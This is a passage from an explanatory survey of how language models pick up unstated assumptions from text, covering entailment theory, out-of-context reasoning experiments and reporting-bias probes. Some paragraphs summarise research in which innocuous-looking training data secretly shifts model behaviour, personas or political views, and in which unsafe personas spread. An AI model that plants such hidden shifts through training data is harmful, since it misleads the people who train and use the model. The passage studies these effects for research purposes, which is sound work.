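The researchers first considered whether writers repeat things in case readers miss them the first time. They adjusted the test for this, but the direction stayed reversed. The adjusted test worked better, but most of the improvement also appeared when they simply inserted blank spaces, which suggests that the models benefited from the extra processing steps. The researchers prefer the explanation that people give details before a conclusion because the details make it easier to understand. In support of this, they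 found that an irrelevant sentence about someone else lowered the scores of entailed pairs in all the models with about 70 billion parameters, though less consistently in smaller ones. They call this evidence weak and acknowledge that the models may simply misjudge the probabilities.

The reversal weakens the reply to Bender and Koller. The theorem was attractive because it gave a rule for recovering entailment from text alone. In practice, the researchers needed labeled pairs, which the octopus would not have, to learn which way to apply the rule, and the direction varied with the type of sentence. The results still show that the models' predictions depend on relations between the meanings of sentences, even though the models learned mainly from text.

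A more general theorem from 2022 still holds despite the reversal. Under this theorem, text probabilities determine a relation such as entailment if, whenever two sets of meanings differ in that relation, people would be more likely to write some text under one set than under the other. This requirement is modest, but the theorem doesn't provide a way to find the relation or establish whether any program could find it in a reasonable time.

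The reversal may also matter less for background assumptions than for conclusions. Reviewers end with a verdict because readers want one, even if it follows from the details, but they don't end by noting that restaurants serve food. Such facts may therefore behave more like "James or Olivia" than like the verdict on the oysters, although the 2024 experiments didn't test them.

### When stating the obvious suggests an exception

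Stating the obvious can also change what a reader believes, as when a dog owner mentions that her dog will be coming back from its walk. *Modeling individual and item differences in atypicality inferences with ACT-R* (2026) discusses the remark "Mary went to a restaurant. She ate there!" A listener may conclude that Mary usually doesn't eat in restaurants, perhaps because she only orders drinks. Not everyone draws this conclusion, and some examples invite it more than others. A program that treated the remark as more evidence that restaurant customers eat would happen to be right about customers in general, but it would miss what the speaker implied about Mary.

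Chi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Hey, guess what*, tested such inferences on about 900 people and 28 combinations of language models and testing methods. In one example, Chedeline tells a friend that Anahita thanked her boss, and then adds, "And hey, guess what, she meant it!" After reading this, people were more inclined to think that Anahita usually doesn't mean it. Three things encouraged this kind of inference: knowing what usually happens, an emphatic phrase such as "hey, guess what", and the chance to learn something unflattering about someone. Some models responded to similar cues, mainly large ones that reasoned step by step before answering. A 2024 experiment with two families of models and only 24 examples had found no such inferences.

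Many models disagreed with people about what usually happens. Chi and colleagues asked both groups questions such as how likely people generally are to mean it when they thank their boss. They measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Only GPT-5.4 with step-by-step reasoning scored above 0.4 for both typical and unusual events, with 0.43 and 0.51. Some of the disagreement probably comes from the human answers, because each was the majority view of just three people and most of the events were plausible either way. Still, a model that doesn't share people's sense of what is normal can't reliably tell when a speaker is stating the obvious.

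### The dispute since 2024

*Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) returns to the octopus and agrees that a model couldn't learn meaning from random marks with no connection to the world. But people produce ordinary text while dealing with things and with each other, and the patterns in it reflect this. The entailment theorem is a specific version of that idea. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that whether the octopus learns meaning depends on the definition of meaning. If a word's meaning is the thing it refers to, the octopus lacks it. If meaning also includes what the philosopher Gottlob Frege called sense, roughly the way a word presents its object, a model's internal representations may carry some of it. Bender and Koller explicitly require a link to something outside language, so part of this dispute is about what to call "meaning".

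Another reply to the octopus argument appeals to structure. Systems trained separately on text and on images represent the relations between things in similar ways, according to *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which concludes that text implicitly carries some connection to the world. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) examines whether these similarities can answer the argument. From relations alone, the octopus might learn how coconuts relate to palms, shells and milk, yet be unable to pick out a coconut. Still, relations may be most of what a model needs to learn the assumption that dogs need exercise.

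The surrounding text is less adequate for learning about color. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) compares text-only models with people born blind who learned about the appearance of animals from language. The blind people's knowledge agrees with sighted people's on most features but differs on color. This fits the finding that speakers often leave out a color when it is predictable.

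The same paper describes a formal 2021 result about what a learner can do with assertions, which are statements like the unit tests in Java code. Assertions can be enough if each expression has the same value wherever it appears. If the value can vary with context, the task may be impossible for any program. Many expressions in ordinary language vary this way, including "my dog".

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language From Textual Corpora*, make the role of context precise. They ask how well any system could recover what a speaker meant from the words alone. They call the intended meaning $M$, the utterance $U$ and the context $C$, and split the remaining uncertainty into two parts:

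$$H(M\mid U)=H(M\mid U,C)+I(M;C\mid U)$$

The left side is how uncertain the meaning is for someone who has only the words. On the right, $H(M\mid U,C)$ is the uncertainty that remains for a listener who also knows the context. The other term is the further uncertainty that knowing the context removes. It grows when speakers leave out what the situation already makes clear.

The authors use an example from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, in which a builder shouts "Slab!" to get a coworker to bring one. Suppose the word could equally well mean "bring a slab", "take it away", "look out for it" or "order another". Someone on the building site knows which. Someone with only the word has two bits of uncertainty, and for four possible meanings Cheng and Cotterell's theorem limits the probability $p$ of a correct answer to

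$$p\le 1-\frac{2-H_2(p)}{\log_2 3}$$

where $H_2(p)$ is the uncertainty about whether the answer is correct. The only solution is $p=1/4$, the same as guessing. No amount of training text changes this, because the word itself doesn't contain the answer. Experiments with artificial languages, descriptions of colors, and Mandarin sentences that leave out a pronoun supported the theory.

The limit applies to what a speaker means on one occasion, so it doesn't prevent a model from learning what slabs are or what builders generally do with them. It is also less severe when the context is written down. Cheng and Cotterell count earlier conversation as context, and a chatbot can read that. If someone has already written that the wall needs one more slab, "bring a slab" becomes much more likely.

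## How training turns scattered hints into general assumptions

One writer blames a chewed sofa on the dog being kept indoors all day, and another turns down a flat because there is no park nearby for the dog. Neither states that dogs need exercise, but training on each text shifts a model slightly towards that assumption, and these shifts can add up.

When a model uses facts that its training documents imply but its prompt doesn't contain, researchers call this out-of-context reasoning. Most experiments on it use fine-tuning, which means training a model further on a smaller set of text after pretraining, the long first stage of training on general text.

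### How small updates add up

Write $\theta$ for all of a model's parameters. After each document $d$, training changes them by a small step:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta+\eta\,\nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(d)$$

The gradient $\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(d)$ is the direction in which the probability of the document rises fastest, and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. Now suppose that moving the parameters in some direction $u$ makes the model behave more as if an unstated fact were true. Document $i$ moves the model along $u$ by $\eta g_i$, where $g_i=u\cdot\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(d_i)$ measures how much assuming the fact would help predict that document. After $n$ documents the model has moved by

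$$\eta\sum_{i=1}^{n}g_i=\eta\,n\,\bar g$$

The push $g_i$ from any one document may be tiny, or even negative. But if the documents depend on the fact, the average push $\bar g$ is positive and the movement grows in proportion to $n$. In a direction that helps only by accident, some documents push the model forward and others push it back, so the movement grows roughly with $\sqrt n$. After 5,000 documents, consistent pushes add up to 5,000 times the average push, while random ones add up to about 70 times a typical push.

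This is a simplification, since the pushes shrink as the predictions improve. It also assumes that a direction like $u$ exists. If the model already represents the fact in some form, a small adjustment may be enough to make that representation affect its predictions. Otherwise, training has to build the representation first.

A model can also improve its predictions by memorizing each document separately. With thousands of different documents, this takes thousands of separate adjustments, while learning the fact behind them improves predictions for all of them. If a few documents appear many times, memorizing them may be easier. Once the model predicts them almost perfectly, they hardly change it any further, and it may never learn the fact.

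### Naming a hidden city

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) published the first clear demonstration in *Connecting the Dots*. They gave five well-known cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict each city's distance and direction from other places. They used only places at least 2,000 kilometers away, so that no nearby town would reveal the city, and added noise to the distances so that the model couldn't match them to memorized figures. No training example named the hidden city or included anything about it except its position.

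Researchers ran the experiment ten times with different code names, using 25,225 training examples each time, or 5,045 per city. The trained models named the city behind a code name 56% of the time on average. They also gave the right local food a 57% probability when the wrong options came from neighboring countries. To answer the food question, a model has to connect the code name to the place and then the place to its food.

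In another task, GPT-3.5 was given only the results of individual coin flips and then had to state how biased each coin was. It takes at least 122 flips to tell with 90% confidence whether a coin lands heads 70% or 80% of the time, so a few memorable examples could not have been enough. The models often gave wrong answers, but those trained on the 80% coin usually assigned a higher probability to "0.8" than those trained on the 70% coin. Using this difference, the researchers correctly identified which coin each model had been trained on for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

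The researchers also trained models on the inputs and outputs of 19 simple functions with random six-letter names. The models could then write a Python definition for most of them, including $x+14$, and work backwards from an output to the input. They had more trouble with functions that combined multiplication and addition. In a further task without function names, they did better than chance at identifying which functions had produced the numbers, but still poorly.

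Treutlein and colleagues also put up to 200 of the same examples into GPT-3.5's prompt instead of training on them. The model did worse on every task and essentially failed on the cities and coins. Going from 10 to 200 examples made little difference. This suggests that the fine-tuned models worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than by recalling a few distances when asked. It doesn't show that training is a better way to learn from hints in general, because the researchers chose tasks that suited training, didn't let the model reason step by step about the examples, and saw better results from prompts in early tests with GPT-4. A recent model that could write out its reasoning might well identify Paris from the distances.

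Results varied across runs and wordings, and Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of 2024 were unlikely to manage anything much more complex. Unlike the octopus in Bender and Koller's argument, GPT-3.5 had already been trained on a lot of text about Paris, including where it is and what people eat there, so fine-tuning only had to attach a new name to what it had learned. The experiment shows that scattered hints can pick out a concept the model already has. It is harder to say whether hints alone can build a concept, such as the idea that a solid object stays in one place at a time.

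### What changes inside the model

In many of these experiments the change is surprisingly simple. Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, repeated the city and function tasks with Google's Gemma 3 12B. They also trained it to choose consistently between a risky and a safe option without labels saying which was which, after which it could describe itself as risky or cautious. A model like Gemma processes text in a stack of layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, or vector, to the next. The researchers fine-tuned a single layer and recorded what this added to the vector at 40 points, half of them in a training example and half in an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. Almost all the additions lay along the same line. Fine-tuning had in effect replaced each vector $h$ by

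$$h' = h + \alpha v$$

where $v$ is the same everywhere and only the amount $\alpha$ varies.

In the model trained to play safe, the words most closely associated with $v$ included "cautious", "lowering", "clarinet" and words for reduction in Chinese, Kannada and Russian. The model still generalized when the researchers skipped ordinary fine-tuning and trained only a vector like $v$. For the cities and functions, they added the vector only where the code name occurred. Their explanation is that the model already has a representation of caution, or of Tokyo, which many of its other abilities draw on. A vector that activates this representation improves the predictions for every training example and also changes answers to questions that training never covered. This fits the sum above, with $v$ having much of the effect of $u$.

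The explanation has gaps. If the vector simply turned "City 12345" into London, it should resemble the difference between the model's internal state for "London" and its state for the code name, but it hardly did. Separate training runs also produced different vectors. When the researchers fine-tuned every layer instead of one, Gemma almost never identified the city or the function, probably because it overfitted the training examples.

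The same process can also link things that don't belong together. In *Generalization or Hallucination?*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) argue from experiments on five language models that correct generalization and invented facts both come from a tendency to associate concepts, whether or not one causes the other. A model that reads about several people who live in Lisbon, speak Portuguese and play chess may reasonably expect the next person from Lisbon to speak Portuguese, but it may also expect that person to play chess, without good reason. In the formula, an accidental pattern in the training text gives a positive $\bar g$ just as a true one does, because the sum depends on what helps predict the text.

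### Stated facts and implied facts

Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, found that whether a model learns a fact best from text that states it depends on what the model has to do with the fact afterwards. They invented countries and capitals and made each capital famous for an animal, so that no model could already know the facts. Copperton, for example, is the capital of Andoria and is famous for its lion. One set of training texts stated each fact in ten different wordings. The other conveyed it only through puzzles. A puzzle about France would color London red, Paris green and Rome blue, and then end with the statement that the capital of France is colored green. To predict the last word, a model has to connect the capital of France with Paris, but the passage mentions London and Rome as often as Paris.

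Meta's LLaMA 3 8B learned to answer simple questions perfectly from both kinds of text. The results differed when a question required using the facts in another way.

| Question | Correct after stated facts | Correct after puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| Which animal is Copperton famous for? | 100% | 100% |
| The same question, with options to choose from | 58.2% | 98.8% |
| Which city is famous for its lion? | 52.5% | 97.5% |
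| Which of two cities' famous animals runs faster? | 65.0% | 84.0% |
| Which animal is the capital of Andoria famous for? | 38.8% | 92.5% |

The question in the last row takes two steps, because the model must first work out that the capital is Copperton. A 70-billion-parameter model showed the same gap, from 35.0% to 91.2%, so size alone didn't make up for how the text presented the facts.

Zhang and colleagues checked what the models had learned by adding a "not":

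$$\frac{p(\text{Copperton}\mid\text{The capital city of Andoria is})}{p(\text{Copperton}\mid\text{The capital city of Andoria is not})}$$

This ratio should be well above 1 for a model that has learned the fact. A model that has learned only that "Copperton" tends to follow "capital" and "Andoria" will give "Copperton" about the same probability either way. After training on stated facts, the ratio was close to 1, although the models strongly preferred Copperton to other cities. It was clearly higher after training on the puzzles.

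The researchers then undid the effects of fine-tuning in some layers but not others, to see which abilities disappeared. After training on stated facts, the simple answers depended on the middle layers, while the multiple-choice answers depended on the lowest third. After training on the puzzles, both depended on the lowest third. So the researchers trained a model on stated facts, reset the upper two-thirds of its layers to their earlier values, and trained it on the same text again. The reset removed the word associations, so the model still had something to learn on the second pass. Two-step accuracy rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lowest layers from the start barely helped, apparently because the word associations formed there instead. The resetting result supports the view that easy associations can use up the training signal before a model learns the fact, though the score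 was still far below the 92.5% from the puzzles.

The puzzles are a poor imitation of how people leave things unsaid, so they don't establish that models learn unstated assumptions better than stated facts. People don't normally tell each other which color the capital of France is. Real writers imply that Copperton is the capital by mentioning a train to Copperton and a protest outside Andoria's parliament, which puts the two names close together, and the puzzles avoid doing that. "Both my legs hurt" likewise puts "both" close to "legs". The puzzles also give the model little else to predict, while in ordinary text one fact affects only a few words among many. When the researchers moved to real facts recently added to Wikipedia, they still used the puzzle format, and the gain for LLaMA 3 8B shrank to 13 points (61.3% to 74.6%). They acknowledge that they compared only two kinds of text and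 studied only fine-tuning.

### From clues to a kind of speaker

A reader who knows Victorian travel writing can recognize it from a page that gives no date. In *Out-of-Context Abduction*, Imran, Lamb and Atkinson (2025) tested a simple version of this skill, in which a model must recognize an example of something it has read a description of. They fine-tuned two OpenAI models on descriptions of three invented chatbots, without any sample conversations. Pangolin always replies in German, Albatross answers every yes-or-no question wrongly, and Axolotl favors words that begin with a vowel. They then gave a model a conversation in which its own earlier replies were in German, and asked its name.

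GPT-4o answered "Pangolin" at least 84% of the time, compared with 49% when it was given no replies. It didn't identify the other two, and the smaller GPT-4o mini identified none. This is a modest success, because replying in German is an obvious habit and Pangolin was already the most common guess. A second test, in which the researchers trained GPT-4o in stages to use more words beginning with vowels, gave some further support. A version that had already been trained on text about Axolotl got as far in four rounds as an ordinary version did in seven.

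Fine-tuning can also change what a model assumes about itself even when no training text states the new assumption. In December 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training on outdated bird names led a model to behave as if it were in the 19th century, an example of what they call weird generalization. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) cites this as one of only a few dozen known cases in which narrow training data changed unrelated behavior. The model could have learned just the names, but it probably learned more because assuming a 19th-century writer makes all of them easier to predict, and earlier training on old books had already linked that period with much else. Researchers haven't settled on this explanation, and Ye and colleagues list several competing ones.

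To find more cases, the researchers ran an automated search for sets of about 150 ordinary-looking questions and answers that, when used for training, caused one of eight target behaviors, including a 19th-century persona. Using a small model with 1.7 billion parameters, the search found 6,575 sets that worked. Of these, 72% also had the intended effect on all five other models tested, so the effects come largely from the data and not from a quirk of one model. When 21 machine-learning researchers read some of the sets and guessed the effects, they were right only 63% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, because most sets caused several of the eight behaviors. The effects were often small, and some disappeared when a model was trained again on the same data. Because the search selected for surprising effects, its results can't show how often they occur in ordinary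 training data.

Training data can shift a model's assumptions without containing anything false or extreme. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned models on narrow sets of defensible answers, some of them about workplace policy or personal finance, and found that the models' political views shifted on unrelated topics. Putting the same examples in the prompt usually shifted the views in the same direction, but much less. People who give a certain kind of answer about office rules often hold certain views on other matters too, and the models seem to have learned this connection from earlier text. If so, a model can adopt an assumption that nobody has written down, as long as the people who hold it tend to write in a recognizable way. A model could come to assume a particular period or culture by default in the same way.

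How far such changes spread may be more regular than the odd examples suggest. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, compared how often fine-tuned models showed a trait on the topics they were trained on, $p_{\text{in}}$, with how often they showed it elsewhere, $p_{\text{out}}$. Across many training settings, the two followed roughly

$$\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{out}})\approx a+b\,\Phi^{-1}(p_{\text{in}})$$

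where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a rate into a position on the bell curve. Models of different sizes, and from different families, shared the same line. Training for longer or with larger steps mostly moved a model along it, so settings that reduced the spread did so mainly by weakening what the model learned on the original topics. Changing which layers the researchers trained could alter the slope $b$. For unsafe behavior, training only the later layers kept the trait strong on the original topics but reduced its spread. This is in line with the finding by Zhang and colleagues that the lower layers held the facts a model could use in new ways, although a city's famous animal and a harmful persona are very different things to learn.

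### From fine-tuning to pretraining

Almost all of this evidence comes from models that had finished pretraining. The experimenters gave them thousands of similar examples about a few hidden facts and little else. In pretraining, the sentences that imply a particular fact are scattered among trillions of words on other subjects, and early on the model has no concept of Paris to connect them to. Treutlein and colleagues noted that this could make the hints harder to combine, though the greater variety of text might help. Zhang and colleagues expected learning from scratch to be harder.

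Pretraining affects what fine-tuning can achieve, but not steadily. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned saved copies of the open model OLMo3, taken from different points in its pretraining, on the city and function tasks. The ability to name the hidden city or function appeared and disappeared from one copy to the next. Other skills were just as unstable. In one test, the answers to a series of sums ran 1, 2, 3 and so on, and the model had to solve the next sum rather than continue the sequence. The largest version got 81% right after 2.17 trillion tokens, none after 2.19 trillion, and 82% after 2.21 trillion. Its scores on ordinary tests stayed stable throughout.

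Wen and colleagues suggest that general solutions compete with simpler patterns for the model's limited capacity, and that the text in each stretch of training determines which prevails. In a small experiment, they could push the model towards either by choosing its next training text. Larger models generalized more often but still fluctuated on harder tasks. The result of a fine-tuning experiment on a single finished model may therefore depend as much on when its pretraining stopped as on what pretraining in general can do.

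To watch a connection form from nothing, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *The Mechanistic Emergence of Symbol Grounding in Language Models*, trained small models from scratch on transcripts of conversations with children. The transcripts include notes about what is happening, such as a child taking a book. The researchers gave every word two unrelated code numbers, one for the notes and one for speech, so the model had no way of knowing at first that the book in the notes had anything to do with the spoken word "book". For each of 100 nouns, they then measured how much a matching note helped predict the spoken word:

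$$G=\log\frac{p(\text{spoken "book"}\mid\text{note mentions a book})}{p(\text{spoken "book"}\mid\text{note mentions something else})}$$

$G$ rose during training in two of the three types of model the researchers tried, including the transformer, the design behind most current chatbots. At first, words that had often appeared near their counterparts in the notes tended to gain the most. Later this relationship weakened while the gains continued. The researchers take this to mean that the models had moved beyond counting which words occur together. The relationship could also have weakened because common words had reached their limit and rarer ones were catching up.

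Stronger evidence came from inside the transformer, where a few components had specialized in carrying information from the note to the point just before the spoken word. Switching these off made the word clearly harder to predict, while switching off the same number of other components at random made no difference. The pattern was similar but weaker when photographs replaced the notes. So a model can learn through prediction to link two sets of symbols without being told that they correspond. Linking "book" to a book in the scene is still much simpler than learning that a book left on the bus isn't also at home.

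A more direct approach is to trace what a model has learned to the documents it learned from. For *LMEnt*, Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025) labeled the people, places and things in English Wikipedia, including those that a passage mentions only as "he" or "the team". They then trained models of up to a billion parameters on this text and saved copies along the way. This let them look up every passage about, say, the Buffalo Bills and see when a model was trained on it. The best predictor of whether a model could answer a question was how many passages mentioned both the subject and the answer. That count was a better predictor than how often either appeared alone or how many people visited their Wikipedia pages. Still, the model sometimes forgot facts it had just seen more than a thousand times.

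For the most frequent facts, the models were more often right when a larger share of the passages used the actual names instead of pronouns or descriptions. This doesn't necessarily contradict the success of the color puzzles, which used full names and left the fact unstated, whereas many Wikipedia passages state the fact and leave out a name. The Wikipedia tests were also mostly simple questions. In the other experiment, models trained on stated facts answered such questions perfectly but couldn't use the facts elsewhere. Counting passages therefore can't show whether a model has learned a fact in a way it can use elsewhere. The Wikipedia results are also correlations, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest rewriting the passages to test whether the names themselves make the difference.

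They also tested whether a false statement in the prompt could change the models' answers, for instance by stating that the capital of France is Rome and then asking for the capital. The models were most likely to repeat the false answer when the subject and the true answer had seldom appeared together in training. If background assumptions behave the same way, the most common ones will be the hardest for a user to correct.

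The method works for facts that connect two named things, because a search can find the passages that mention both. It would be much harder to apply to the assumption that dogs need exercise. The relevant passages include the one about the chewed sofa, which doesn't mention exercise or walks. Labeling every dog in the text wouldn't distinguish that passage from all the other passages about dogs.

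## What tests reveal about models' picture of ordinary objects and events

It is hard to search trillions of words for every passage that hints that dogs need exercise, so researchers have mostly tested what a trained model expects. They call such a test a probe. The best-known probes of everyday knowledge date from 2020 to 2023 and were run on models far weaker than today's. But most of those models had no later training as chatbots, so the results come close to showing what word prediction alone teaches.

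### How probes work

The simplest probe is a sentence with a blank, such as "A ___ has fur". The model assigns a probability to every word that could fill the blank, and researchers check how high their intended word, such as "bear", ranks. A high rank shows that the model connects the word with the property, but a low rank is harder to interpret because "dog" and "cat" fit the blank just as well. Small details of wording also affect the ranking. Weir and colleagues noticed that models tended to complete "A ___ buzzes" with "bee" but "An ___ buzzes" with words like "insect", so they left out every concept that starts with a vowel sound.

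Researchers can avoid the problem of too many good answers by ranking only a fixed list of candidates, such as eleven colors. This gives a clear score. But a model that knows nothing will still get some answers right, and common words have an advantage whatever the question is. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, corrected for this in some of their tests by subtracting the score that an answer $y$ gets when "N/A" replaces the question $x$:

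$$\text{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid x)-\log p(y\mid \text{N/A})$$

If a model favors "happy" over "resentful" before it has read anything about the person, the subtraction removes that head start.

A third method compares the probabilities a model gives two whole sentences. "The teacher bought the laptop" and "The laptop bought the teacher" contain the same words, so a preference for one can't come from how common the words are. It may still not come from knowledge of the world, because the score estimates how likely somebody is to write the sentence, and people write about some unlikely events more readily than about ordinary ones.

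These methods all use the model's probabilities. Researchers can also ask the model a question directly, but then the answer also depends on how well the model handles the question and the required answer format. *A suite of LMs comprehend puzzle statements* (2026) reexamines an earlier comparison in which models seemed worse than people at understanding simple statements. It reports that the comparison overrated the people and underrated the models, and that Llama 2 70B's accuracy was near the maximum when measured by its probabilities.

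### Guessing the animal from its properties

Weir and colleagues took their properties from a psychological study in which people listed what they associate with hundreds of everyday concepts. For each of 266 concepts, they started with the property that most people had named and added others one at a time, up to ten in total, which made 2,660 prompts. The largest version of RoBERTa, a relative of BERT trained on much more text, filled "A ___ has fur" with "dog", "cat" and "fox". When the researchers added that the thing is big and has claws, "bear" rose to second place behind "cat". It came first after they also added that the thing has teeth, is an animal, eats, is brown and lives in woods.

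The researchers summarized the results as a mean reciprocal rank, which averages one divided by the rank of the right word over all $n$ concepts:

$$\text{MRR}=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_i}$$

Given one property, RoBERTa scored 0.23. Given ten, the four models scored between about 0.5 and 0.85, with RoBERTa the highest. These scores are averages, so 0.5 could mean that the right word always came second, or that it came first half the time and far from the top otherwise. A score of 0.85 means that the right word came first for at least 70% of the concepts, because a word that doesn't come first contributes at most one half. A perfect score was impossible because some sets of properties fit more than one thing, such as a list that matched both a buffalo and a cow.

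Visual properties, such as having fur, helped less than facts about where a thing lives or what it does. Reporting bias would lead to this result, since people seldom describe how familiar things look. But the visual properties in the study also applied to about six concepts each on average, compared with three for the other properties, so they narrowed down the answer less even for someone who knew all the properties.

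The researchers then reversed the test, asking RoBERTa to complete "Everyone knows that a bear has". It gave "teeth" a probability of 36% and "claws" 18%, followed by "eyes", "ears" and "horns". The people had most often said "fur", which wasn't among RoBERTa's top five words. All of RoBERTa's answers except "horns" are true of bears. People listing an animal's properties pick those that distinguish it, and are more likely to say that a cow moos than that it has a heart. The human lists therefore have a reporting bias of their own, and a model could have accurate information about bears and still match the lists badly.

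### How often people breathe and die

Recognizing a bear requires only an association between words, but Gordon and Van Durme's comparison of breathing with murder concerned frequencies. In *Do Neural Language Models Overcome Reporting Bias?*, Shwartz and Choi (2020) repeated that comparison with BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They estimated from US statistics how often events from blinking to being murdered occur in a person's lifetime. They had the models complete phrases such as "The person is" and compared the models' scores with these estimates and with counts from web text.

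The models did worse than the counts. On a measure of distance from the real frequencies, where zero is a perfect match, the counts scored 2.94, RoBERTa 3.08, and BERT and GPT-2 3.77. The models were more accurate than the counts for some frequent actions, such as blinking and eating, but less accurate for breathing and thinking. They also exaggerated rare events, including dying, even more than the text does. The words BERT rated most likely after "The person" included "wins", "died" and "dies", each with a probability above 10%. Shwartz and Choi suspect that this comes from Wikipedia, which has many articles about dead people. RoBERTa, which was trained on web pages, overestimated how often people are murdered or arrested.

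The models may contain better estimates of real frequencies than these scores suggest. Shwartz and Choi partly acknowledge this when they note that a model's scores don't represent frequencies. As with planes that crash or land, a model that matched the real frequencies would predict text badly. The phrase "the person" also tends to occur in police reports and legal writing, where arrests are more common than in everyday life.

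Shwartz and Choi also tested whether models can use sentences about disappointed expectations, such as "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break". Each test question described an event and offered two possible causes or effects. In one, a girl finds a bug in her cereal, and the options are that she loses her appetite or that she pours milk in the bowl. In the basic version of the test, the model scored sentences that joined the event to each option with words like "so" or "as a result", and its answer was the option in the sentence it rated most likely. In the extended version, it also scored sentences such as "Yet, somehow she did not lose her appetite", on the theory that people only bother to deny outcomes they would normally expect.

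| Model | Correct with "so" | Correct with "yet … not" added |
|---|---|---|
| GPT | 59% | 56% |
| GPT-2, smallest | 58% | 59% |
| GPT-2, largest | 61% | 60% |
| XLNet, smaller | 55% | 49% |
| XLNet, larger | 43% | 42% |

Always choosing the more common answer position would have scored 55%, so even the basic version barely worked. The additional sentences usually made things worse. One model rated it plausible that a cook ran out of onions and yet, for some reason, the cook's eyes did not water. It had linked onions with watering eyes and gave too little weight to "ran out" and "not". Other researchers had found the same weakness with negation in models of that period. This weakness makes it less likely that these models had learned much from such sentences, because a model has to register the "not" to learn what the writer expected. It is weak evidence about later models, which handle negation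 far better.

### From green bananas to yellow ones

Color is a cleaner test than breathing because people can say directly what color a thing usually is. Shwartz and Choi had tested color with sentences from Wikipedia, but they took the correct answers from the same biased text, and those answers included a blue cat. Paik and colleagues instead built their color dataset from people's ratings of how often each of 521 objects appears in each of eleven colors. They sorted the objects into 198 with one typical color, such as carrots, 208 with a few, such as apples, and 115 that could be any color, such as shirts.

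The text fit the theory of reporting bias well. In Google's collection of books, a color word came right before the object's name in 5.6% of mentions of one-color objects and in 20.3% of mentions of objects that could be any color. "Green banana" was more than four times as frequent as "yellow banana". For one-color objects, the color mentioned most often was the right one only 43.9% of the time.

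The models of 2021 were no better. The best version of RoBERTa chose the right color for 42.9% of the one-color objects, GPT-2 for 40.4% and ALBERT for 34.3%, even though Paik and colleagues tried several phrasings for each object and kept the best result. Overall, the models' color choices resembled the text more than they resembled people's judgments. In *Visual Commonsense in Pretrained Unimodal and Multimodal Models*, Zhang, Van Durme and colleagues (2022) extended the test to shape, material, size, and which things appear together. They took the correct answers from labeled photographs, which can also mislead. A "mouse" in the photographs is usually black because it belongs to a computer. In Wikipedia, the typical penguin is blue because there is an article on a species called the blue penguin. Zhang and colleagues found that larger models did no better and concluded that the solution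 lay in the data rather than in model size.

That conclusion held only for the small models they had tried. In *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?*, Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues (2022) gave the color test to several sizes of OpenAI's GPT-3 and Google's PaLM. The prompt was "It is known that most bananas have the color", either alone or after five solved examples about other objects. The table shows how often each model chose the right color for objects that have only one. OpenAI didn't publish the sizes of the GPT-3 versions, so the sizes listed for them are outside estimates.

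| Model | Parameters | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 Ada | 350 million | 20.2% | 19.7% |
| GPT-3 Babbage | 1.3 billion | 30.8% | 32.3% |
| GPT-3 Curie | 6.7 billion | 39.9% | 53.5% |
| GPT-3 Davinci | 175 billion | 71.2% | 82.3% |
| PaLM | 8 billion | 34.8% | 53.0% |
| PaLM | 62 billion | 44.4% | 73.2% |
| PaLM | 540 billion | 53.0% | 80.8% |

The largest models gave nearly twice as many correct answers as the text counts did. Even this understates their accuracy, because Liu and colleagues examined ten of the largest PaLM's errors and judged only one, that picnic baskets are red, to be a clear mistake. As GPT-3 grew, its color rankings also came to match people's judgments more closely than the text counts. With five examples, the smallest GPT-3's rankings had a correlation of 0.42 with the text counts and 0.25 with people's judgments, compared with 0.56 and 0.62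 for the largest.

Several things could explain the change. The counts cover only a color word directly before the object, but a model can also learn from a recipe that says to wait until the bananas have turned yellow. Large models may be better at remembering such longer passages, according to Liu and colleagues, so some of their success may be recall of text that resembles the prompt. Large models may also have learned what "most" means. People write about green bananas without saying that most bananas are green, so a model that takes the word into account can ignore much of the misleading evidence. GPT-3 and PaLM also learned from different text than Google's books, though Liu and colleagues doubt that this could account for so large a gain.

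In the two right-hand columns of the table, five examples about other objects raised the largest PaLM's score by 28 points. Those examples don't include the color of a carrot, so the model must have had much of the knowledge already and needed the examples to identify what kind of answer was expected. The smallest GPT-3 gained nothing from them, either because it lacked the knowledge or because five examples weren't enough to bring it out. Researchers who test models with a single bare prompt may therefore attribute failures to reporting bias when some have more to do with the prompt.

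*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* describes people born blind, whose knowledge of color, like the models', differed from sighted people's. This suggests that the difficulty lies partly in what people choose to say and not only in how models learn. The success of the largest models in 2022 implies that ordinary text does contain the typical colors of many things, but that learning them from text takes far more of it than anyone hears in a lifetime. The comparison is loose, since the blind people answered questions about animals and the models about things like carrots and street lights. It would also be hard to repeat with today's leading models, because most have learned from pictures as well.

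### Impossible and unlikely events

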